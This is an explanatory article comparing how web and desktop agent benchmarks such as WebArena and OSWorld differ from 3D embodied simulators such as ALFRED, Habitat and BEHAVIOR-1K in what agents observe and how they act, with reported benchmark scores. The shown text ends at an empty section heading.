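# How web and desktop agent benchmarks differ from 3D embodied simulators in what agents see and do

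## Agents, environments and the benchmarks compared

An interactive benchmark tests AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps. The tester places the agent in an environment, gives it an instruction, lets it act, and then checks what it achieved. Two kinds of interactive benchmark have developed in parallel. In one, the environment is software, such as a shopping site, a browser, or a whole desktop computer. In the other, it is a simulated building, which the agent sees through a virtual camera mounted on its simulated body. Researchers call this second kind of agent embodied.

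Web and desktop benchmarks share nearly all of their formal structure with 3D embodied simulators. People usually describe the two families as opposites, in that a web agent reads tidy text and picks commands from a list, while an agent in a simulated kitchen gets only pixels and has to steer a body. This contrast is partly right, especially for the older web benchmarks, but it treats what an agent sees and how it acts as a single difference when the two can vary separately. By late 2026 it also no longer fits the best desktop agents.

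### The loop of observation and action

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark of desktop-computer tasks, defines a task as a goal-augmented partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state, and the agent receives an observation, which is whatever the environment shows it at that step. The agent responds with an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a reward function assigns the result a number.

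"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means one observation does not reveal everything relevant about the state. "Goal-augmented" means the reward depends on a goal, here a written instruction, so the same clicks can succeed under one instruction and fail under another.

Written out, the process is a tuple (S, O, A, T, Ω, r, γ, ρ₀, G, p_g, φ):

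- S is the set of states, including parts of the system that never appear on screen, and O is the set of observations. The function Ω governs what the agent observes of a state.
- A is the action space, the full set of actions open to the agent. The transition function T: S × A → S gives the state that follows each action.
- G is the set of goals, and the reward function r: S × A × G → [0, 1] scores the outcome against one of them.
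- ρ₀ and p_g are the probability distributions over starting states and goals. The discount factor γ and the map φ from observations to goals come from reinforcement learning and do no work in scoring a finished task.

In one OSWorld task that illustrates the loop, a user wants to delete any cookies Amazon might have saved. The state is the entire virtual machine, including open windows, files on disk and the browser's cookies. The observation is a screenshot, a text listing of what is on the screen, or both. Neither shows the cookies at the start, so the agent has to find them, perhaps by opening the browser's menu, then its settings, then the page for stored site data. After each action, such as `click(300, 540)`, the machine responds and the agent gets a new observation. The loop stops when the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or reaches the step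 limit, which was 15 in the original experiments. A script then checks the browser's cookie data for entries from amazon.com and gives a reward of 1 if it finds none.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) and *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also define their website tasks as partially observable decision processes. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a suite of household, navigation and robot-arm tests, uses nearly the same tuple for an agent with a camera in simulated rooms. Each observation is an image Iₜ, and the agent keeps a history hₜ = (a₀, I₁, …, aₜ₋₁, Iₜ) of past actions and images. It picks its next action using a policy π(aₜ | L, hₜ), which assigns probabilities to actions given the instruction L and the history. The reward is 1 if the final state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise.

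Past observations matter because the current one may not show everything the agent needs to know, a problem called partial observability. In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to collect rubbish from several places. When the robot faces the bin, its camera image looks much the same whether it has cleared one place or three. Adding the three most recent observations to the robot's input raised its success rate from 42% to 63%.

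Formally, then, a robot looking for a towel and a desktop agent looking for a settings page have the same kind of problem. The two problems differ in their observations (O) and actions (A). Benchmark designers choose some of these, and the people who run the benchmark often choose the rest.

### Models and the software around them

These benchmarks test two kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, which may be a line of code that moves a mouse or the name of a skill for a robot to perform. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is similar to a VLM but is trained to output robot movements directly. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes a VLA that won a 2025 contest on household tasks.

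The model runs inside a harness, the software that formats observations, parses actions and sets step limits. In the first OSWorld experiments, the harness gave the model the three most recent observation-action pairs and ended the run after 15 steps. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists an August 2026 run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a limit of 100 steps.

A harness can account for much of an agent's score. *RoboHarness* (2026) tested a general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on ten simulated household tasks and reported that it outperformed VLAs. But a person had written a separate prompt for each task, including a procedure for accomplishing it, so the scores partly reflect that person's work. It is safer to read any score in this field as measuring the model and its harness together.

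### The software benchmarks

WebShop, from Princeton University, is the oldest and simplest of the three. Yao and colleagues scraped 1.18 million products from amazon.com, built a mock shop around them, and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping instructions. The shop has four types of page, and the agent can only type a search or choose a button. To let the benchmark scale, a program calculates the reward from the type, attributes, options and price of what the agent buys, so nobody has to grade purchases by hand. In 2022 the best model fully satisfied 29% of the instructions, compared with 59% for practised human shoppers.

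WebArena came a year later from Carnegie Mellon University and is much closer to ordinary web use. It has 812 tasks on working websites, which include a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing an online store, plus extras such as a map and a copy of English Wikipedia. In one task, the agent must plan a route around Pittsburgh's art museums and write it into a file in a code repository. Zhou and colleagues host the sites themselves because live sites change their content and block bots, which would make results from different months hard to compare. The tasks come from 241 templates, so many are variations of one another. The best agent in 2023, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

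OSWorld tests agents on a whole computer rather than only in a browser. Xie and colleagues created it partly because earlier web benchmarks left out ordinary actions such as right-clicking. Its 369 tasks run on a real Ubuntu system in a virtual machine, with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice, Thunderbird and the image editor GIMP. Of these tasks, 101 need more than one application, and 30 are deliberately impossible. Computer science students who did not know the software beforehand completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best agent of 2024 completed 12.24%.

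That gap has closed. Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% in Yutori's copy of the official table, and the top system of any kind scores 90.2%. Newer versions therefore try to leave agents more room to improve. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) splits more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to show where agents go wrong. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% there and 83.4% on OSWorld.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a harder successor, with 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent in that paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them. Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 41.7%, according to Steel.dev's *osworld 2* leaderboard. That result used modified tasks and grading, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

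### The simulated rooms

Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and partner universities (2017) released *AI2-THOR*, with 120 rooms that artists modelled from reference photographs. Its selling point was objects that change, such as a microwave that opens, a loaf that separates into slices and a tap that runs.

The best-known set of tasks for the AI2-THOR simulator is *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019). It contains 25,743 English directives for 8,055 demonstrations of chores, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. An automatic planner produced the demonstrations using privileged information, which is information from the simulator's internal state that a real sensor would not supply. The agent being tested sees only the egocentric view from its own camera. The first baseline succeeded less than 5% of the time.

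Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) prioritised speed in *Habitat*, a simulator that Facebook AI Research built with several universities and Intel Labs. It could render over 10,000 frames per second on one graphics card, compared with tens for AI2-THOR, which let them train agents on 75 million steps of experience. The task in the 2019 paper is plain navigation. The agent receives the coordinates of a target relative to its own position and has four actions: turn left or right by 10 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop. A later version, Habitat 2.0, added object handling.

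For BEHAVIOR-1K, Li and colleagues, a team centred on Stanford University, asked 1,461 people what they would want a robot to do for them. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top and playing games near the bottom. The team turned the answers into 1,000 activities, set in 50 scenes with more than 9,000 object models. The simulator, OmniGibson, also handles liquids, cloth and heat.

In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams compete on 100 of the activities, twice as many as in 2025. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), entrants get 200 demonstrations per activity, about 1,950 hours in all, which people recorded by controlling the robot remotely. The robot has a wheeled base, two seven-joint arms, and cameras on its head and both wrists.

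### Two claims inside one contrast

In 2019 Savva and colleagues contrasted embodied AI with "internet AI", by which they meant recognising patterns in fixed datasets. An agent that shops or files bug reports acts in an environment, so by their definition it has as much in common with a robot as with an image classifier. Yao and colleagues instead contrasted the web with games and 3D navigation. In 2026 the start-up Steelman Labs complained in a blog post, *Computer use is far from solved*, that benchmarks such as WebArena and OSWorld mostly offered "clean text representations and small pre-defined action spaces".

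That complaint contains two claims, and each has an embodied counterpart:

1. **About observation.** Interface agents read a structured observation, one that already lists the elements with their names and properties. Embodied agents see raw pixels, an image with no labels attached.
2. **About action.** Interface agents choose symbols, such as a numbered button or a named command. Embodied agents control a body and must specify its movements.

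In WebArena, the agent can read a web page as an accessibility tree, a text list of the page's elements originally made for screen readers. If the tree contains "[1582] Add to Cart", the agent can issue `click [1582]`, and the environment finds and clicks the button.

OSWorld can supply a similar tree, but the agent must specify the coordinates of the pixel to click. In one logged run, the agent took an icon's listed position (1793, 920), added half the icon's width and height, and clicked the resulting point.

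In the embodied test EB-ALFRED, the ALFRED portion of EmbodiedBench, the agent receives a camera image and a menu of 171 to 298 high-level actions. These are named skills, such as "find an apple", that the simulator carries out. *MobiAgent* (2026) describes a robot policy for BEHAVIOR-1K that has no such menu. The policy takes camera images of 224 × 224 pixels and outputs a 32-dimensional block of movement commands.

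| | Agent chooses a named or numbered option | Agent specifies a position or movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reads labelled text** | WebArena: accessibility tree, click on a numbered element | OSWorld in tree mode: accessibility tree, click at pixel coordinates |
| **Agent sees images** | EB-ALFRED: camera image, menu of named skills | BEHAVIOR-1K with MobiAgent: camera images, continuous arm and base movements |

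The right-hand column ranges from a mouse click, which is a single pair of numbers, to the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where a robot had to keep moving correctly for 6.6 minutes on an average task.

The first claim fails for other set-ups of the same benchmarks, even though both examples in the top row are software and both in the bottom row are 3D. OSWorld also runs on screenshots alone, which puts a desktop agent in the bottom right cell beside the robot. Claude Fable 5 scored its 86.0% without an accessibility tree.

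3D simulators can also give agents more than camera images. AI2-THOR returns the state of every interactable object along with each image, and the researcher decides how much of it to pass to the agent. *AgentSpec* (2026) tests agents on seven ALFRED tasks with camera images and a structured list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres. Even the BEHAVIOR Challenge allows more than raw pixels. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) lists depth readings and the robot's joint positions among the permitted inputs.

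Two older experiments each changed either the observation or the action space and kept the other roughly the same. Xie and colleagues kept the action space fixed and found that GPT-4V completed 5.26% of OSWorld tasks from screenshots and 12.17% when it also had the accessibility tree.

Li and colleagues kept the camera images the same and changed the actions. On three household activities, a policy that went straight from images to joint commands never succeeded, while one that chose among six named skills, such as pick, place and wipe, succeeded between 42% and 77% of the time. This gap can't be attributed to the actions alone, because the two policies also used different learning algorithms, and the "pick" skill fixed the object to the gripper once the fingers touched it. Much of the skill-based policy's advantage came from this simplified grasp, since its success rate also fell to zero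 when the researchers required a physically realistic grasp at test time.

What an agent sees and what it can do are separate design choices, but the effect of one depends on the other. When Yang and colleagues removed the images, performance dropped by 40% to 70% on tasks with low-level actions, where the agent has to specify each small movement itself. On EB-ALFRED, however, GPT-4o did about as well without images (58.0%) as with them (56.3%). A likely reason is that the menu of skills names the objects in the scene and the simulator reports in words whether each action worked, so the agent gets much of the information that a labelled observation would provide.

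## What a web or desktop agent sees

Before an agent can press "Add to Cart" on a shop's website, the harness has to present the page to the model. The four common ways of doing this differ mainly in how much of the screen's content another program has already identified. That help made a large difference on OSWorld in 2024. The best desktop agents of 2026 can do without it, but it still raises other agents' scores, especially on websites.

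### One button in four forms

The same button might reach the model as any of the following:

| Form | What the model receives for the button |
|---|---|
| HTML from the DOM | `<button type="submit" id="addtocart" class="action primary"><span>Add to Cart</span></button>` |
| Accessibility tree | `[1582] button 'Add to Cart'` |
| Set-of-marks | A screenshot with a box numbered 17 around the button, plus a line of text such as `17 button Add to Cart` |
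| Raw pixels | A coloured rectangle with some lettering, somewhere in a screenshot |

The HTML version comes from the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's tree of all elements on a web page. It keeps the button's exact identity and its place in the page's structure. It also includes much that a shopper never sees, such as scripts, styling rules and hidden elements. All of this uses tokens, the units in which models process text and images and for which providers charge. Yet HTML is a poor guide to how a page responds to the mouse. People can tell that something is clickable because the cursor turns into a hand. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *WEBSERV* that models without such cues often click on things that do nothing.

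Lu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that condenses the DOM. It deletes scripts, media and anything invisible, merges containers that only hold other containers, and keeps a short list of attributes. It then adds cues from the live page, such as marking an element as clickable if the cursor would change over it. Using Claude 4.5 with the condensed DOM, their agent completed 46.7% of the shopping tasks in WebArena-Lite, a reduced version of WebArena. That result isn't due to the filter alone, since the system also waits for each page to finish loading before showing it to the model.

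The accessibility tree is more compact than the full DOM. Zhou and colleagues explain that WebArena's version is a subset that gives each element's role, text and properties, such as whether it can receive keyboard focus. A button's line contains what the agent needs to press it and leaves out colours, pictures and most of the layout.

Trees can still be very large. On OSWorld's Ubuntu desktop, Xie and colleagues found that the unfiltered tree usually ran to over a million tokens. They discarded elements that were invisible, inactive or had no name, text or image, and kept only the tag, name, text, position and size of the rest. About 90% of observations then fitted into 6,344 tokens. An agent that reads a filtered tree sees only the parts of the screen that the filter's designers judged relevant.

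Set-of-marks is a screenshot with numbered boxes around the elements an agent can use. It preserves the look of the page, and the model can answer with a box number instead of working out coordinates. But in OSWorld the boxes come from the accessibility tree, so errors in the tree also appear in the boxes, and Xie and colleagues saw misleading boxes in some programs. The model also has to process a text list of the boxes as well as the image. In April 2024, Xie and colleagues estimated that running GPT-4V on the whole benchmark cost about $100 with screenshots alone and $500 with set-of-marks or the tree.

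A plain screenshot shows only what a sighted user would see. At OSWorld's standard resolution of 1920 × 1080, it is a grid of about two million pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. It has no labels identifying buttons or marking where they begin, so the model has to recognise a button and then, in most set-ups, give the coordinates of a point inside it. However, in *WebMall*, a benchmark of simulated online shops, Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) found that a screenshot took only a fifth to a third as many tokens as the average accessibility tree.

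### What WebShop and WebArena offer

Yao and colleagues built WebShop with two versions of every page. HTML mode contains the page's full HTML, so a person can use the shop in an ordinary browser. Simple mode strips out extra markup, leaving the text and the available buttons. People did the tasks in HTML mode, while every model was trained and tested in simple mode, so the 59% success rate for practised shoppers and the 29% for the best model come from different views of the same shop. Besides the text, the main imitation-learning agent used the product's picture, processed by an image-recognition network.

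Yao and colleagues decided against having agents learn from the raw pixels of pages rendered in HTML mode because they thought this would leave agents with low-level actions that carried too little meaning. Simple mode also made it practical to try WebShop-trained agents on amazon.com and ebay.com, since a short program could translate unfamiliar pages into the same format.

Web benchmarks have offered pixels almost from the start, though many agents ignored them. World of Bits, an early benchmark of small web tasks, gave agents both pixels and the DOM, and its successor MiniWoB++ still does. Farama Foundation's *Observation Space* page for MiniWoB++ lists a screenshot and a record of each visible element's position, size, tag, text and colours.

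WebArena lets the tester choose what the agent sees. Each observation includes the page's address and the open tabs, and presents the current tab as HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree. The tester can also limit the content to the viewport, the part of the page visible in the window. This keeps long pages within a model's input limit, but the agent then has to scroll to find a button lower down. Without this limit, a text-reading agent gets the whole page at once, including parts that a person would have to scroll to see. Structured text can thus reduce partial observability as well as the work of recognising things.

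### OSWorld's comparison of four inputs

In the best-known test of these options, OSWorld (Xie et al., 2024) gave agents the same desktop tasks with four kinds of input. GPT-4 and the original Gemini-Pro could read only text, so they were tested on the text-only input, and their image-reading versions, GPT-4V and Gemini-ProV, were tested on the other three.

| Model | Tree only | Screenshot only | Screenshot and tree | Set-of-marks |
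|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 / GPT-4V | 12.24% | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 11.36% | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini-Pro / Gemini-ProV | 2.37% | 5.80% | 3.48% | 1.06% |
| Gemini-Pro-1.5 | 4.81% | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Claude-3-Opus | not tested | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |

GPT-4o gives the clearest comparison because the same model was run on all four tests. Removing the tree cut its score by more than half, while removing the screenshot made almost no difference. GPT-4 and GPT-4V show the same pattern, so nearly all of the OpenAI models' performance came from the text.

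That wasn't true of every model, even in 2024. Gemini-Pro-1.5 scored about the same with the tree, the screenshot or both. Gemini-ProV's score fell from 5.80% to 3.48% once it had the tree, but that is a difference of only about nine tasks. When scores are this low, a few tasks can change which input ranks higher.

Xie and colleagues interpreted the gap for GPT-4V and Claude-3-Opus as a sign that these models could not yet perceive interface elements accurately. The tree gives labels and positions as text, so the model can copy a location instead of estimating it from the image. The researchers noted the opposite result for Gemini-ProV but didn't explain it.

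They gave three reasons why set-of-marks had not helped more:

- Desktop screens are dense. A spreadsheet has so many cells that the boxes themselves become clutter.
- Some programs supply poor accessibility data, and the boxes are then wrong.
- Some tasks require a point that no box marks, such as a particular spot in a picture.

The last reason needs qualifying, because the prompt let the agent give coordinates where no box fitted. But the text that came with set-of-marks listed box numbers instead of positions, so the agent would have had to estimate those coordinates from the image, as a screenshot-only agent does. These reasons matter more for some models than for others. GPT-4V completed only one or two fewer tasks with set-of-marks than with the screenshot and tree, whereas GPT-4o's score fell by more than half. Claude-3-Opus and Gemini-Pro-1.5 did best with set-of-marks.

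The tree's advantage also varied with the type of task. On tasks in everyday programs such as Chrome and Thunderbird, GPT-4 with the tree scored 25.64% and GPT-4V with screenshots scored 7.58%. On the 101 tasks that involved several applications, GPT-4V with screenshots scored higher, at 6.04% to 2.97%. That difference is about three tasks, so it is only weak evidence that the tree wasn't better for every type of task.

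Despite the low scores, Xie and colleagues wrote that screenshots alone "should be the ultimate configuration in the long run". Every graphical program can be shown in a screenshot, but some have incomplete accessibility trees or none. An agent that watches a computer through an external camera has no tree to read. Long trees also slow the model down.

### Sharper images, longer histories and moved windows

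Xie and colleagues then varied the observations. They ran two of these tests on a tenth of the tasks, or about 37, so each task accounted for nearly three percentage points of the score.

The first experiment used screenshots shrunk to between 20% and 80% of their original width and height. When GPT-4V had only the screenshot, it did better with larger images. One likely reason is that it saw a smaller picture but still had to give coordinates for the full-size screen. Agents using set-of-marks avoided this problem because they could answer with a box number. Their score improved at 768 × 432 pixels and fell at the smallest size. With so few tasks, the improvement may be due to chance, but the contrast between the two kinds of agent is what one would expect if locating things was the main difficulty for screenshot agents.

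The history test changed how many past observations and actions the model received. More history helped with set-of-marks, which includes text, but not with plain screenshots. Xie and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were worse at drawing context from a series of images than from a series of texts. A little history may still have mattered, since an earlier prompt with worked examples and the current screen, but no past steps, reached only 2.79% from screenshots.

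For the window test, the researchers picked 28 tasks on which the set-of-marks agent did fairly well, with a success rate of 50.79%. Before each run they disturbed the desktop in one of three ways:

| Change to the desktop | Success rate | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.79% | |
| Window moved | 36.50% | 28% |
| Irrelevant windows opened and maximised | 25.39% | 50% |
| Window shrunk to its minimum size | 15.04% | 70% |

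These figures come from the paper's chart, which doesn't support the drops of 60% and even 80% reported in the text. Part of the decline may also come from task selection. If the researchers picked tasks on which the agent had happened to succeed, a second run would probably score lower even on an undisturbed desktop, but that could hardly explain a fall to 15%.

The agents could sometimes switch between windows, but they failed to maximise a window that was too small and carry on. This is a problem of partial observability, since a tiny window hides most of its controls and the agent has to act to reveal them. The agent in this test had structured information, in the form of numbered boxes and a text list, but it still failed on changes that a person would deal with in a second or two.

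### From 12% to above 83%

Screenshot agents improved quickly after that. LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* leaderboard lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14.9%, higher than the best tree-reading agent in the original paper. Other developers continued to combine inputs. *Agent S* (2024) describes an agent that used both the screenshot and the tree, with text recognition to add items missing from the tree.

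By June 2025 the best agent had reached 42.5%, according to *OSWorld-Human* (2025). The following month, the benchmark's makers released a repaired version and reran a range of agents on it. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports these results:

- CoAct-1, a system that coordinates several models, completed 60.76% of the tasks.
- Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.9%.
- UI-TARS, a model trained specifically to use computers, completed 40.0%.
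- GPT-4o completed about 5%.

GPT-4o had scored 5.03% from screenshots on the original tasks, so its result suggests that the repairs did not make the benchmark much easier. Better agents probably account for most of the rise. Longer runs also helped, as OpenAI's o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on how many steps it could take.

In 2026 agents passed the human score of 72.36%. GPT-5.4, a model from March, scored 75.0% on LLM Stats' *OSWorld-Verified* leaderboard. The top score on LLM Reference's *OSWorld-Verified* page was 85.0% on 9 June, from a table Anthropic published at a launch. Claude Opus 5 has scored 83.4%, according to the *OSWorld-Pro* paper, and Claude Fable 5 has reached 86.0%.

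The comparison with people is rough. The human score comes from students new to the software, who did the original tasks. The agents did the repaired version, and Xie and colleagues let testers skip eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. Neither difference is likely to explain the agents' lead of more than ten points, but a practised user might well score higher than those students did.

### What the leading agents look at now

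The strongest results no longer depend on structured text, since Fable 5 reached its score without a tree. Steel.dev, which ranks a different set of systems, puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first and credits that result to the version of the model that takes images, not the related text-only version.

Benchmark designers have also moved toward screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers tasks on several operating systems, can supply trees but uses screenshots alone in all its main experiments. Screenshots are available on every platform, whereas the quality of a tree depends on the program. *Tactile* (2026) calls screenshot-first control the dominant design for many computer-use agents.

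Training is a likely reason for the change. XLANG Lab attributed the success of two specialised models, UI-TARS and OpenCUA, mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. GPT-4V had little comparable training in turning a screenshot into a click.

*DSAgentBench* (2026), a set of data-science tasks on a desktop, still gives agents both the screenshot and the tree in its main experiments. The stated reason is that the combination improves grounding, the step from an intention to the exact place to click. A leaderboard can't show whether the tree would also help the top agents. Testing that would require running Fable 5 with and without a tree in the same harness.

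### Where structured text still helps

WebMall makes that kind of comparison for less specialised agents. Its four simulated electronics shops contain 4,421 product offers, and its 91 tasks require agents to search across them, for example to find the cheapest offer for a particular phone. Peeters and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in four set-ups: the tree alone, the tree with a memory scratchpad, the tree with a screenshot, and a screenshot alone. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed in the three set-ups without the scratchpad.

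| Model and type of task | Tree | Tree and screenshot | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: cheapest product | 54.4% | 43.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4: vague request | 64.4% | 50.6% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4: cart and checkout | 100% | 100% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4: whole purchase | 62.5% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus: cheapest product | 54.4% | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus: vague request | 38.3% | 28.6% | 0% |
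| Qwen 3.6 Plus: cart and checkout | 78.6% | 67.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus: whole purchase | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0% |

Both models did clearly better with the tree than with the screenshot, and usually did worse when given both than with the tree alone. The only gain from adding the screenshot, for GPT-5.4 on whole purchases, appears to come from one task out of eight. The scratchpad raised GPT-5.4's score on cheapest-product tasks from 54.4% to 63.3% but lowered its score on vague requests from 64.4% to 54.7%. Qwen, which tended to visit more pages, benefited more consistently.

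The 2024 result still appears to hold, but the screenshot-only agents in WebMall had an unusual handicap. To click an element, they had to name its ID and could not point to a place on the screen. Qwen often failed because it lost track of which ID belonged to which visible element and kept clicking one that was out of date or invisible. This setup tests matching pictures to IDs as much as understanding screenshots. GPT-5.4, after all, scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified.

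Screenshots also saved less money than their size would suggest. GPT-5.4 averaged 31 steps per task with screenshots and 25 with the tree, mainly because it got lost more often with screenshots. Using screenshots reduced its total input by only about a fifth and the cost per task from $0.40 to $0.34.

A poor score from screenshots can reflect the harness more than the model's ability to interpret images. In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) set agents 135 hospital paperwork tasks on mock patient-record, insurance and fax websites. In their standard harness, agents generally did better with the tree than with screenshots. But two of the models did much better from screenshots when they ran in their developers' own computer-use software. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 36.3% of the tasks, up from about 15% in the standard harness, and GPT-5.4 completed about 27%, up from about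 6%.

The same accessibility tree can be presented to an agent in different ways. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) tests a method that removes repetition from the tree, groups related elements and detects pop-up windows that block the rest of the screen. The agent's success rate on desktop tasks was 15.6% with an ordinary text version of the tree and 20.7% with the reorganised one. None of the three changes produced a gain by itself.

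The tests that favour trees also tend to use good ones. In HealthAdminBench every control has a clean, stable identifier, but Bedi and colleagues say real hospital and insurance systems typically don't expose these. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examines the accessibility data behind several collections of phone app screens used to train and test agents. Developers are supposed to write a short description for any element that has no text of its own, but they often leave it out. Without it, an "Add to Cart" button that shows only a picture of a trolley may appear in the tree as a button with no name, while the screenshot still shows the trolley.

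This is a reason to treat the accessibility tree as useful but fallible, as some newer designs do. The system in *Tactile* tries the accessibility data first, then looks for readable text on the screen, and falls back on the image when neither is enough.

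## What an agent in a 3D simulator sees

The image from an embodied agent's camera has no labels, like a plain desktop screenshot, but it changes every time the agent moves and never shows what is behind the agent or inside a closed cupboard. The image is rarely the only input. Most simulators can add distances, object outlines or the agent's exact position, and in some tests these have raised scores far more than the image did.

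### The sensors in three benchmarks

In ALFRED, the agent gets one colour image per step. Shridhar and colleagues saved these images at 300 × 300 pixels and shrank them to 224 × 224 for their baseline model. They don't give the camera's field of view. The agent also gets a written goal and step-by-step instructions, such as "Walk to the coffee maker on the right." It doesn't receive segmentation masks, which mark the pixels belonging to each object. To pick up a mug, it has to produce its own mask of the pixels where it predicts the mug is.

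Habitat gives its agents more information. For their 2019 navigation experiments, Savva and colleagues used a colour camera mounted at a height of 1.5 metres, which produced 256 × 256 pixel images with a 90-degree field of view. Some agents also received a depth image of the same size, in which each pixel records the distance to the surface in that direction. All agents, including those with no camera, had an idealised GPS and compass that gave their exact position and their heading relative to the goal.

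OmniGibson, the simulator for BEHAVIOR-1K, offers the most types of observation. It can supply colour, depth and segmentation images, laser distance readings, and readings of the robot's own joints (proprioception). It can also compute which way each surface faces and how each point in the image is moving. Yet the skill-based policies that Li and colleagues trained used only a 128 × 128-pixel colour image and a signal for whether the robot was holding something.

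OmniGibson's images are also unusually realistic. Li and colleagues had 60 people rank images from five simulators, and OmniGibson scored 3.20 on a scale where 5 is best, against 1.74 for Habitat 2.0 and 1.73 for AI2-THOR. But those people saw images of 1280 × 720 pixels, while the policies received images with less than a fiftieth as many pixels, which may have lost much of that realism.

### One view at a time

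The view is egocentric, so what the agent can see and how large things look depend on its position. Habitat's 90-degree camera covers a quarter of the horizontal circle around the agent. At 10 degrees per turn, the agent needs nine turns to replace the whole view.

In a 256-pixel-wide image with a 90-degree viewing angle, an object w metres wide that faces the camera from d metres away is about 128w/d pixels wide. The 128 is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle. A mug 8 centimetres wide covers about 10 pixels at 1 metre and about 3 pixels at 3 metres, which is too few to tell it from a glass.

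Nearer objects also hide farther ones, which is called occlusion. OmniGibson counts an object as being in the agent's field of view if the object covers at least one pixel of the camera image. By that rule, a mug behind a kettle is in view even if only the tip of its handle shows. A mug in a closed drawer covers no pixels, so the agent has to open the drawer to see it, however good its image recognition is.

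The agent has to make such searches, which ALFRED's planner could skip because it had privileged information. Even a clear view doesn't show what has already happened, as with the robot that collected rubbish. A potato in front of a microwave can look much the same before and after heating, and Shridhar and colleagues found that their baseline sometimes heated an egg several times. When they also trained it to estimate its progress, its success rate in familiar rooms rose from 2.1% to 4.0%.

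### A camera frame beside a screenshot

A camera frame and a desktop screenshot are both grids of coloured pixels, but they differ in almost everything that affects how hard they are to interpret.

| Property | Desktop screenshot | Camera frame |
|---|---|---|
| Readable labels | Most controls carry a word or a familiar icon | Few objects carry any text |
| Viewpoint | Always flat and head-on | Changes with every step and turn |
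| Scale | Fixed unless someone zooms or changes a setting | Shrinks with distance |
| Lighting | None, apart from colour themes | Shadows, reflections and dark corners |
| Hidden content | Behind other windows, inside menus, further down the page | Behind furniture, inside containers, behind the agent |
| Bringing it into view | Click, scroll or switch windows, often in one action | Turn, walk, look down or open a door, often over many actions |

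Labels are probably the most important difference between a screenshot and a simulated household scene. Buttons are designed for people to read and often have a word such as "Save" printed on them, so a model that reads well can recover from the screenshot alone much of what an accessibility tree would have listed. Household objects seldom have such labels. In one exception, from an ALFRED example, a person describes a book as the one that says *Probabilistic Robotics*.

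Objects also vary more in appearance in a room. ALFRED, for example, has 30 different apples. Shridhar and colleagues measured the effect of this variety by moving the agent through a correct demonstration up to a certain stage and then letting it take over. Once it had reached the right place, their best baseline scored 32% at picking up the object in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones, on a measure that also penalises extra steps. At heating objects, it scored 85% in familiar rooms and 89% in new ones, which the researchers attribute to microwaves looking much alike from one kitchen to the next.

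Screenshots and camera frames are therefore unstructured only in the sense that nobody has labeled them. A screenshot has the order its designers gave it, with words, straight edges and familiar symbols. A camera frame has the order of physical space, where solid things have boundaries and near ones cover far ones, and the agent has to infer objects and distances from that.

The simulator renders each image from a complete and highly structured record of the scene. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), the forerunner of BEHAVIOR-1K, requires any simulator that runs its activities to track each object's identity, properties and state. In most tests, the agent doesn't have access to this record.

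### One kitchen, three descriptions

Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug from a closed cupboard, and it gets the kitchen in one of three forms.

An **object list** might read "fridge 1, closed; cupboard 3, closed, contains mug 1". The robot no longer has to recognise objects or search for the mug, because the list includes the mug's location. It still has to plan, for example by opening the cupboard before reaching inside. If the list has no coordinates, the robot must also find its way to the cupboard.

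A **map** is a floor plan with the robot's position marked, so the robot doesn't have to work out where it is and can choose a route with a shortest-path calculation. But an ordinary floor plan doesn't show the mug or the height of the shelf, and every closed cupboard looks the same on it.

With a **camera frame**, the robot still has to recognise the cupboards, judge distances, keep track of its position and remember which doors it has already opened. But the frame may show things that the makers of the list and the map didn't think to include, such as a puddle on the floor or a crack in the mug.

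Every object on a list can be labelled even if the list leaves out other objects in the scene. With the short-range list in *AgentSpec*, an agent that has to put a heated apple in the fridge must get close to an apple before the apple appears on the list. Labels save the agent from having to recognize objects, but it still has to search for them unless the list includes hidden objects.

### The same chores in text and in 3D

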